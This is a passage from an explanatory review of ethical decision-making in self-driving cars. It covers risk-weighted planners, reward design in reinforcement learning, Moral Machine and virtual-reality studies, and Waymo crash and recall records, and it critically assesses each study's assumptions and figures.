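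Their own planner has three modes. Egoistic mode minimises the expected severity of collisions for the car, altruistic mode minimises the expected severity of the same collisions for other road users, and collective mode minimises the average of the two. At one simulated T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car stopped to let it pass. In a merging scene, though, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and dropped back to a larger gap when they couldn't.

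Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 CommonRoad scenarios seven times each, to cover the three modes and three levels of uncertainty about the car. Compared with egoistic mode, collective mode reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7%. Collective mode therefore puts the car's passengers at slightly more risk, but it generally reduces the risk to people around them by a larger percentage.

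Altruistic mode had the worst overall result. It put a lot of extra risk on the car without consistently making anyone else much safer. At the T-junctions, the altruistic car even came closer to the nearest vehicle on average (3.6 to 4.0 m) than the egoistic one (4.1 m).

These percentages measure the same kind of cost that the planner minimises, not crashes or injuries, so a planner designed to minimise collective cost was likely to do well. T-junctions account for 547 of the 683 scenarios (80%), so the totals mostly describe one type of manoeuvre. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models of what other people expect a self-driving car to do are still at an early stage. The network that predicted traffic often gave physically impossible results, which they replaced with a simple extrapolation.

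The collective cost also omits collisions among other road users, since it covers only their collisions with the car. In Lin's example, a car turns out of the way of a pickup truck, which goes on to kill two children. This planner would count the turn as a reduction in risk.

### Assumed scenes and assumed injuries

In both studies, the other vehicles follow fixed paths whatever the car does. A real driver might brake on seeing the car turn across his path, or speed up because he expected it to give way. Such simulated traffic also can't show whether drivers would learn to take advantage of a cautious car, which is one of the problems the responsibility term is supposed to solve. Many of the scenes are deliberately dangerous, so the crash counts don't show how often a car would crash on real roads. Neither study describes a scene with an animal.

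The simulated injuries are also assumptions. The Munich harm model reduces real crashes to a few inputs, such as mass and speed, while Tolksdorf and colleagues estimate severity from kinetic energy. A small error can change which path the planner chooses. If the passenger's expected harm on path B were 0.28 instead of 0.30, the planner with equal weights would choose B instead of C. Running more simulations wouldn't expose such an error, because the only injuries in a simulator are the ones the formula predicts. To check the formula, researchers would need injury data from real crashes that they had not used to build the model.

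### Supervising a planner with human reasons

Some researchers leave the planner unchanged and add a supervisor that can make it replan. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on an everyday problem. A car is behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road and can overtake only by entering the oncoming lane, which traffic rules prohibit.

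The supervisor calculates three scores between 0 and 1. The policymaker's score drops when the car crosses the centre line, the cyclist's when the car is too close or follows closely for too long, and the driver's when the car has spent more than 10 seconds within 12 m of the cyclist. If any score falls below 0.7, the planner has to find a new path, and it may then reduce the penalty for using the oncoming lane. Without the supervisor, the car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With it, the driver's score fell below the threshold after 11.5 seconds, the car overtook, and the trip took 18 seconds.

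The result depends heavily on the shape of the scores. For a car that is *d* metres over the centre line, the policymaker's score is *e*<sup>−0.2*d*</sup>, so a car 1.7 m into the oncoming lane still scores 0.71, which the supervisor would accept. The cyclist's score falls below 0.7 whenever the car is within about 6.2 m of her. No overtake on an ordinary two-lane road leaves that much room, so none can satisfy everyone. Following from more than 12 m back would keep all three scores at 1, because the driver's score counts only time spent closer than that. The supervisor would therefore allow the car to stay behind the cyclist indefinitely. The supervisor can detect when the scores conflict, but Suryana and colleagues leave the choice between conflicting reasons to future work.

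In a companion paper, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) score four trajectories for a car behind a cyclist on a road 7 m wide with no oncoming traffic: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. With equal weights for policymaker, driver and cyclist, the small-gap overtake ranks first, even though it brings the car closest to the cyclist, and staying behind ranks last. The small-gap overtake probably scores well because each score is an average over the whole trajectory, and the car is close to the cyclist only briefly. None of the scores includes the probability of hitting her.

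Suryana and colleagues multiply the total by a balance factor that falls as the weights become more unequal, to discourage designers from ignoring anyone. But for any given weights, the factor is the same for all four trajectories, so it can't change which one is chosen. The researchers report that small changes in the weights can abruptly switch the choice from one trajectory to another. The supervisor makes it easier to see why a car crossed the line, but one cyclist on an otherwise empty road is a very limited test.

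### Learning from human preferences

*The Ethical Decision Head* describes a component that learns its priorities from people's judgments. It takes over when braking can't prevent a collision and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. It is trained on 200 written scenarios, each reduced to 40 numbers such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction.

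Two raters with no training in ethics looked at pairs of outcomes and picked the more ethical one. A reward model learned from their choices to give each action a score. If the model scores one outcome a point higher than another, it predicts that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring outcome 73% of the time. The component then trained on a mixture of these scores (70%) and fixed safety rules (30%).

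For the utilitarian version, the correct action was the one that hit the fewest pedestrians. After training with the raters' preferences, the component chose correctly in only 42.5% of test scenarios. When trained instead directly on a reward for the right outcome, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The paper concludes that the raters favoured self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the component accurately learned this preference.

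That conclusion is hard to accept on this evidence. The component trained on preferences never swerved left, although swerving left was correct in half of the 200 scenarios. Always swerving left would have been right about half the time, which is better than 42.5%. The result looks at least as much like failed training as like a moral lesson. The two percentages may not be comparable either, since 42.5% is 17 of the 40 test scenarios, but no whole number out of 40 gives 90.3%. The paper also acknowledges that two raters are too few to distinguish a common human preference from a personal quirk.

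The scoring rule is also narrower than "minimise casualties" suggests, because it counts only pedestrians. A swerve into a wall that kills everyone in the car is scored as harmless, as is a swerve into a dog. Self-sacrifice would often be the correct answer under this rule, so it does not easily explain a low score.

The Kantian version tests even less, because its correct action is always to stay on course and a component that ignored the scenario would get every answer right. It serves only to check that the training software works. Neither version has driven even a simulated car, because each scenario is a single choice and the picture from the CARLA driving simulator is only an illustration. The component also can't brake, although braking would make many unavoidable collisions less severe.

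### The crash rate that a reward accepts

Researchers also use rewards to train cars for ordinary driving, through reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out how many crashes such rewards would tolerate. The method compares three trips. In one the car stays parked, in another it reaches its destination, and in the third it crashes halfway. If *G* is the total reward for a trip, there is a probability of success *p* at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

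$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

On average the car then completes *p*/(1 − *p*) successful trips for each crash, plus the half trip that ends in the crash. For a route of length *L*, the distance per crash is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+0.5\right)L$$

Suppose that a car earns 10 points for completing a 1 km route, 5 for getting halfway and none for staying parked, and that it loses 20 points if it crashes. A trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 5 − 20 = −15, so driving and staying parked score the same on average when the car completes 60% of its trips. That is 1.5 completed trips for every crash, or 2 km of driving including the half kilometre before the crash. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked if the car crashes less than once every 2 km. To raise that threshold to a million kilometres, the penalty would have to be 10 million points.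 With a penalty below 5 points, even a trip certain to end in a crash would score higher than staying parked.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications and examined ten closely, nine of which gave enough information to calculate how their reward functions scored a crash. Under seven of the nine, a trip that ended in a crash scored higher than staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as the team's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

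These were research projects, and one was a racing game, so the result doesn't describe cars on the road. A car trained on a lenient reward may also crash much less often than the reward would allow. But the calculation exposes errors that are easy to miss when reading the formula. All eight research teams that explained how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

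If the collision penalty is raised to a realistic level early in training, when the car still drives badly, the car learns not to move. *DriveMind* (2025) found that software trained with a reward of −1 for a collision and nothing for anything else settled on speeds close to zero. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and increasing it to the realistic level as the driving improves.

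They also suggest that designers could split the collision penalty into harm to humans and animals, harm to objects, and repair costs. Few other technical papers treat animals as something a car can harm.

Later reward functions vary widely. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the simplest safety term, a fixed penalty for a collision, gives a near miss the same score as safe driving. Some designers therefore penalise short times to collision, or make the penalty depend on speed. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists another fix, a small bonus for every moment without a collision, though a car could presumably also earn this bonus by staying parked.

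A few rewards now distinguish between victims. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and takes off 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. By Knox's method, counting only these points, driving would score the same as staying parked even if the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist once every 1.1 trip lengths. Safety limits outside the reward could make the trained car far stricter. The car also loses 15 points for leaving the road, so these penalties don't favour steering into an empty ditch over hitting a pedestrian.

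The reward in *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) doesn't distinguish between victims. It gives −5 for any collision and the same for straying more than 0.5 m outside the drivable area. The collision check covers every object the system is tracking, so a dog or a traffic cone would count as much as a child if the system tracked it. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) increase the collision penalty with speed and draw its weight at random between 0 and 1, so the software trains under both careless and careful settings.

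None of these numbers comes with proof that people would agree with it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a way to check using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward preserves people's preferences between trajectories. A designer has to find out what those preferences are before using it.

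## Surveys and driving experiments with people

Researchers have used online surveys and virtual-reality driving experiments to find out what people want from a self-driving car. The answers depend heavily on the question, and people can approve of a car that sacrifices its passengers without wanting to own one.

### Approving of a car and buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys, each of between 182 and 451 Americans. Participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and received 25 cents each. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose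 with the number saved and was already strong when five would be saved.

In the third survey, participants imagined riding in the car with someone else, such as a family member. Even with a relative on board, their average rating of the morality of sacrificing the passengers was above the midpoint of the scale, but they didn't want to buy a car that would do it. Their median likelihood of buying was 19 out of 100 for a car that minimised deaths and 50 for one that protected its passengers even if this killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A program that killed the passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

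Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer is tempted by a car that protects its occupants. Gogoll and Müller wanted the state to solve a similar dilemma by imposing a single setting. Participants in the last two surveys disliked that solution. Average support for enforcing such sacrifices by law stayed below the midpoint in every scenario, and the median likelihood of buying fell from 59 for an unregulated car to 21 for a regulated one. The regulated car was also the one that would sacrifice its owner, so the fall doesn't measure dislike of regulation alone.

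Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths could lead to more deaths by putting people off a safer technology. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year and self-driving cars would prevent 90% of those deaths, matching the most optimistic estimate the researchers cite for accidents. If the law prevented a tenth of the remaining 100 deaths, it would save 10 lives a year. Delaying the switch to self-driving cars by one month would lead to 75 more deaths, which is more than the law would prevent in seven years. The reasoning is sound if people act as they answered, but in 2015 they were answering questions about hypothetical purchases. Someone who hails a robotaxi doesn't buy it and probably knows nothing about its cost function. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that opinion on such a new issue may not last.

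### How the Moral Machine separates nine preferences

The same three researchers helped create the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a self-driving car can stay on course or swerve, and the visitor chooses which of two groups will die. In one example, the brakes have failed. Staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. If a visitor spares the passengers, that one answer can't show whether they care about age, the law or the people in the car, or simply want the car to stay on course.

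The website separates them by randomising the details. Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 test six factors twice each: species, number of lives, age, gender, fitness and social status. The website also varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. In the dilemmas about age, for example, the younger group is as likely as the older one to be in the car's path or crossing illegally, so these influences cancel out over millions of answers.

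Awad and colleagues measure each preference as a difference between two probabilities. For age, it is

$$P(\text{spared}\mid\text{young})-P(\text{spared}\mid\text{old})=0.49$$

Visitors to the Moral Machine website spared the younger group in about 75% of the dilemmas that required a choice between younger and older people. This was one of their three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and sparing the larger group. They moderately preferred to spare pedestrians who were crossing legally. Their preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were so weak that Awad and colleagues consider them of little use to policymakers.

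The average doesn't show how many people hold a preference firmly. A value of 0.49 could mean that every visitor spares the young about three times in four, or that 49% always spare them and the other 51% ignore age, sparing each group half the time. In the second case, a car that favoured the young would follow a principle that slightly more than half the visitors don't share.

The strength of the preferences also varied between countries. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. In the Southern cluster, which covers Latin America, France and some territories with French influence, the preference for sparing humans over pets was much weaker. Spain is in the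 Western cluster, so a car that followed local preferences would need different weights in Spain and France. Respondents in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare people who crossed illegally, and those in countries with more economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing characters of high social status.

The respondents chose to play an online game, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want. They also argue that the clusters match known cultural groupings, which would be unlikely if the answers were mostly noise. This is good evidence that the differences between countries are real, but it doesn't show that the respondents from any one country represented its population.

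### An option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine gave people no way to say that a car should favour neither group. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people from samples designed to resemble the American and British populations. About half had to say, for example, whether a car should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results. The other half could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

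Of those who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women, but when equal treatment was also an option, 97.9% chose it. Even a faint preference is enough to settle a forced choice between groups that differ only in gender, so a large majority for saving women doesn't mean that people want cars to take gender into account. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

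In a reply published alongside the criticism, the Moral Machine team argued that the wording favoured equality, because the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. The team said that treating children and elderly people equally could also be described as killing them indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording with another 843 Americans. In this version, the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Support for equality fell by between 16 and 27 percentage points on half the questions. Even so, 92.6% wanted the car to ignore gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% social status. A majority, 53.1%, now wanted it to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

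The team also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could use, after their 13 dilemmas, to set how much each factor should matter. The midpoint meant no preference. Among 585,531 users, the preferences for humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally remained strong. For gender and fitness, the most common setting was no preference. The two methods clearly disagreed only on social status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but set the slider to equal treatment. The researchers accept that the dilemmas may have picked up a bias that users would not want a car to act on.

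The slider data has a weakness because each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference, based on the dilemmas they had just answered. To address this, the team separately analysed users who had moved a given slider, but people who adjust a starting value often stay close to it.

The main unresolved disagreement is about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while most people who answered with a slider favoured the young. On the other personal features, people usually chose equal treatment when it was an option, which fits the German rule against distinguishing by personal characteristics. People favoured saving the larger group whichever method was used.

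"Treat equally" is also ambiguous, as is the European ban on weighting by personal characteristics. Either could let a planner use age to estimate each person's risk, or rule out using age at all. Nobody asked the respondents which they meant. Bigman and Gray suggest that a car could ignore such features or fail to detect them, which is closer to ruling them out.

### Placing the car in the lane

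The Moral Machine's scenarios assume that the car can identify exactly who is in front of it and predict with certainty who will die. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project manageable. Later experiments included uncertainty. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, had participants program a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most saved the pedestrians, but the risk of injury to each side affected participants' choices.

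Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, removed the forced choice. They showed 1,807 Germans a self-driving car between two other road users and let them move it sideways in 99 small steps. Moving the car closer to one side made a collision there more likely. Any collision would kill everyone involved, and the car couldn't hit both sides. The overall risk of a collision was lowest in the middle position.

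Participants moved the self-driving car away from the vehicle with more people in it. When the self-driving car was empty, each passenger added to one vehicle, while the other held one, shifted the car by about 2.2 steps. Going from one passenger in each vehicle to five against one therefore shifted it by about nine steps. When participants imagined themselves in the car, the same change shifted it by six to seven steps, and the difference was not statistically significant. They were apparently willing to accept a slightly higher risk of dying to reduce the risk to a larger group.

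How far should a car that minimises expected deaths move? Suppose the probability of a collision on either side falls exponentially with distance, at a rate *a*. If a collision would kill *n*₁ people on one side and *n*₂ on the other, the expected number of deaths is lowest when the car is at a distance

$$x=\frac{1}{2a}\ln\frac{n_1}{n_2}$$

from the middle, on the side where fewer would die. With an empty car between vehicles carrying five people and one, the logarithm is ln 5 ≈ 1.61. With a passenger in the self-driving car, a collision kills six or two, and the logarithm is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The car should therefore move about a third less. Participants moved it about a quarter less, which is roughly what they would do if they counted themselves as one life among the others. But the difference is small enough to be chance, and since participants saw the probabilities only as red bars, nobody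 can say whether they moved the car as far as the formula requires.

Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may be milder when people face small risks instead of certain death. This is plausible, but their evidence is weaker than it looks because they asked people where the car should drive, not which car they would buy. Bonnefon and colleagues' participants also gave self-sacrificing answers to the moral question, and became selfish only when they thought about buying. Krügel and Uhl propose a better test, in which participants would lose real money whenever their car crashed.

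To check that people understood the task, Krügel and Uhl ran a follow-up with 108 participants, 92% of whom knew that the middle position was the safest for them. However, in a preprint with the same title, Krügel and Uhl (2022) report that only the 1,807 of 4,104 participants who answered two control questions correctly went on to place the car. The sample matched the German population by age, gender and region, but left out everyone who found the instructions confusing.

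Carmakers already have to decide where in its lane a car should drive. Krügel and Uhl cite a 2014 Google patent, with Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov as a co-inventor, for a car that could keep further from a lorry on one side even if this brought it closer to a small car on the other. The patent doesn't show that any car on the road does this. If one did, it would shift risk towards the people in the small car each time it drove between two such vehicles, even when there was no emergency.

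### Driving in virtual reality

Answering a survey is very different from steering a car. In virtual-reality experiments, participants sit in the driver's seat of a simulated car and have a few seconds to choose a lane. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) found that drivers generally spared the larger number of people, and that putting some of the people on a pavement made only a limited difference. This finding is a problem for Lawlor's view that a car should protect people in safe spaces even when more people are in the road, at least if designers want cars to do what drivers do.

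Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, tested whether the headset affects the choices. In their first experiment, 85 people chose between two obstacles, such as a child and an elderly person. Some wore a headset and had about four seconds to choose, while others used an ordinary screen with no time limit. Everyone saw the dilemmas both as realistic scenes and as text. In a second experiment, 93 people did the task in virtual reality, with either about four seconds or less than two. Across all conditions, participants spared children about 90% of the time and elderly people about 10%. The method made little difference, except that participants spared elderly people somewhat more often in the realistic scenes, perhaps because some had trouble telling them apart from younger adults.

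In other dilemmas, the results depend heavily on the method. In the footbridge problem, the only way to save five people from a trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, includes a 40-person study in which 70% pushed him in virtual reality but only 20% endorsed doing so in a survey. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that driving dilemmas are different because the participant is already driving, so both options may feel like actively causing harm.

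When participants had only 1.2 to 1.6 seconds to respond, their preference for sparing the young weakened. Sütfeld and colleagues couldn't tell whether people had pressed the wrong button, mistaken one kind of person for another or run out of time to think. A small study in the review suggests that perception may matter more than values at such moments. Its 32 drivers had two seconds to react and poor visibility. When they could avoid five pedestrians by hitting one, only 43% did so. When the alternative was an empty path, 62.5% took it, so more than a third failed to make a choice that needed no moral reasoning. Eye-tracking showed that drivers looked to the side less often in the critical moments. A car that learned crash behaviour by imitating them would copy this narrowed attention along with any values they had.

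Experiments on self-sacrifice have produced different results. According to Pucci and Gagliardi, about 70% of participants in one study were willing to sacrifice themselves for a group of five to seven pedestrians, and 82% sacrificed themselves in another. In a third study, with only 15 participants, nobody did. Participants who drive off a virtual cliff are not hurt, so even the highest figure is weak evidence of what people would do in a real car.

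Several of the studies that agree most closely come from overlapping teams at Osnabrück University. Participants in the 2019 experiments sacrificed the elderly nine times in ten. They were mostly students, with average ages of 23 and 21, and hardly any were elderly themselves.

### Why these choices give no weight for a dog

Surveys and driving experiments agree that people put humans before animals, but that isn't enough to set the weight *w* in a cost function. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, had drivers choose between pairs of objects, animals and people. They found that they could describe the choices by giving each obstacle a single value *v* on a common scale. In a logistic model of this type, the probability that a driver spares *A* and hits *B* is

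$$P(A\text{ spared})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)}}$$

If a person's value is 3 points above a dog's, drivers spare the person 95% of the time, and if the gap is 6 points, 99.8% of the time. The gap measures how reliably drivers choose the person, not how many dogs a person is worth. Someone who values a dog at a tenth of a human life and someone who values it at a millionth will both spare the person every time. The Moral Machine's preference for humans over pets has the same limitation.

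In the earlier example of a dog in the lane, the car braked only if *w* was above 0.0022, and none of these results shows whether people would set it higher or lower. To find out, researchers would have to ask people to choose between a dog's death and a small risk to a person. Sütfeld and colleagues ask what an algorithm should do if it must either almost certainly kill a dog or take a 5% risk of injuring a human. If the injury counted as a tenth of a death, anyone who accepted the risk would be valuing the dog at more than 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. But the drivers in their experiment chose between collisions that were certain to happen, so their choices don't show what risk they would accept.

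Krügel and Uhl's method could answer the question if one of the two road users were a dog, but their scenes contained only cars and cyclists. Bigman and Gray didn't ask about animals. The strongest agreement in this research, that a person's life comes before a dog's, is therefore the least useful to an engineer, because hardly anyone proposes designing a car to do the opposite.

### What people accept and what a car ought to do

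Even if researchers measured every weight precisely, designers would still need a reason to use them. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but this wouldn't mean that people wanted to share the road with racist cars. If a majority's preference isn't enough to justify discrimination by race, anyone who wants cars to favour children needs an argument beyond the majority's preference for saving the young.

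Researchers differ on how far such studies should guide the design of self-driving cars. Faulhaber and colleagues state in the full title of their paper that their driving study "provides guidelines" for these cars. Sütfeld and colleagues write in their 2019 paper that such studies are not meant to be a blueprint, though they can show where people's intuitions conflict with regulations. Krügel and Uhl suggest training driving software on the judgments of a representative sample of citizens. They argue that people who answer in advance can state a principle, whereas a driver in a real situation will follow his own interests. But their sample covered only people aged 18 to 69, and software trained on such a sample could shift risk onto children and people over 69 without their consent.

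Surveys are better evidence of what people will tolerate. Awad and colleagues warn governments to expect a strong backlash if they give children no special protection, as the German rule requires, and a self-driving car then kills a child to save somebody else. They may be right, but 80% of respondents in Bigman and Gray's survey chose equal treatment for young and old, which makes the prediction less certain. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions against drawing early conclusions from public surveys on questions this complex. Awad and colleagues also accept that opinions may change once self-driving cars make such choices and the victims are real people.

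### Interviews about everyday driving

Interviews can bring out people's reasons, which the clicks and steering movements in these experiments don't record. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on self-driving cars, 12 from universities and six from industry. The experts watched a video of a car behind a cyclist travelling at half the car's speed. Solid double yellow lines prohibited overtaking and there was no safe place to pass, but the oncoming lane was empty. The car's passenger had to get to an important meeting.

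The experts' answers covered 13 categories of reasons that a car should take into account. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about traffic law, and they disagreed more about how to balance efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a car should be able to depart from the rules, within limits, when strictly obeying them would undermine something more important. D'Amato and colleagues' principles are stricter and allow a car to break the traffic code only to avoid an imminent collision.

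The researchers found their 18 experts through their own professional networks and referrals, and 17 of them worked in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. The scenario explained why the passenger was in a hurry but not what the cyclist wanted, so the experts had to imagine her side. Cyclists might well value the passenger's punctuality less than the experts did, and a planner with weights based on these interviews would overtake cyclists even though nobody had asked them for their views.

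## Robotaxi crashes and the rules behind them

Some of the people who build self-driving cars say that a good one will never face the kind of dilemma that researchers build into surveys and simulators. Robotaxi crash records can't fully settle whether that's true, but they include several cases in which a car followed its rules and did damage that its designers clearly didn't want.

### Whether robotaxis meet dilemmas

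David Twohig, a former Waymo executive, says that journalists and philosophers discuss the trolley problem but engineers don't, because a self-driving car must never get into one. He explains in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) that engineers design the car to avoid such situations and, unlike people, never to react too late. Volvo's self-driving vehicle division takes a similar view.

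This is a sensible design goal, but it covers only the car's own mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that other drivers can still run into a car that makes no mistakes. Other drivers can also create an emergency directly in front of it. In San Francisco in 2023, a driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi travelling below the speed limit, and the robotaxi reached her less than a second later.

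The most useful independent figures on safety come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported, so the researchers read the companies' reports and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than the human rate, partly because about half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside.

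The study is much less informative about pedestrians and cyclists, who feature in most dilemmas. Waymo's 64 crashes included one with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Human drivers would have had about 4 with pedestrians and 2.5 with cyclists over the same distance, but these numbers are too small to rule out that the cars did worse than people on either count. There were no deaths, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 fatal crashes on average, so a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

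Waymo's own figures cover a longer distance, more than 220 million miles, and show 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 93% fewer injuries to pedestrians, according to Slotkin's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026). Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 serious crashes that the company reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and concludes that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them. Zipper's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) answers "We Don't Know". That is hard to dispute for companies other than Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that they don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate a crash rate.

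Crash reports give the type of collision, the speed and the injuries, but not what would have happened if the car had taken another path, so none of these figures can be used to count dilemmas. A rough upper limit can be worked out from the data in Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's car was standing still in 28 of the 64 crashes, which leaves 36 in which it was moving and might have had a choice of what to hit. This is one every 1.4 million miles, or about a century of driving for somebody who covers 14,000 miles a year. Most of the 36 were probably not dilemmas either, because a car that another driver hits from the side usually has no time to choose.

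So a forced choice between victims is rare for any one car, as the engineers say, but it may not be rare across a fleet. At the same rate, 200 million miles would include about 140 crashes in which the car was moving. If even a few of those involved such a choice, it would be wrong to say that this never happens. The upper limit also leaves out collisions too minor for a driver to report, which presumably include most collisions with small animals.

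### A child near a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi was passing an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off when a child stepped into the road from behind an SUV. According to the company's account in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who had minor injuries and walked to the pavement.

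The collision may well have been unavoidable by the time the child appeared, but it doesn't seem to have been a dilemma. KQED mentions nobody else in danger, and the obvious response was to brake, which removed nearly 90% of the car's kinetic energy before the impact.

Waymo says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the car and the imagined driver both braked from 17 mph at 8 m/s², the car hit the child at 6 mph rather than 14 mph only because it started braking about a quarter of a second sooner. On the same assumption, the car needed 3.6 m to stop and had just under 3.2 m. It would have stopped in time if it had approached about 1 mph more slowly.

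Waymo's comparison therefore tests how quickly the car reacted, but not whether it should have been driving more slowly past an SUV outside a school at drop-off time. Billy Riggs, a management professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymos keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. He is right about that, but a careful parent might drive well below the limit there. The choice of speed is the kind of everyday decision that Himmelreich wanted philosophers to study, and here it probably mattered more than anything the car could have done once it saw the child. Federal investigators opened inquiries into the crash.

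### The pole with a low damage score

Companies don't publish their cost functions, so outsiders must infer a car's rules from recall reports and investigations. A car may hit an object because it didn't detect it, detected it but gave it the wrong value, or applied a rule in a situation the rule wasn't meant for. Engineers would fix each of these faults differently, but a report that describes only the collision doesn't show which fault caused it.

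On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix when it drove into a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt, and the car suffered some damage. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions for such a crash, all of which had to be true at once:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
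- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pull-over.
- There was no other object near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

Waymo doesn't define "damage score" in the report and marks the cause of the defect as not reported. The term suggests an estimate of how bad it would be to hit the object, but it could refer to damage to the car, the object or people. Waymo presumably included the score because a car needs some way to tell a pole from a drifting leaf.

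The perception system must have detected something there, because it gave the pole a score. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who writes the blog Safe Autonomy, thinks the software correctly classified the object as a utility pole, but somebody had set a value that in effect marked all utility poles as acceptable to hit. He admits he is speculating about the mechanism. The recall report fits his explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the software could also have misjudged what this one pole was and given it a low score.

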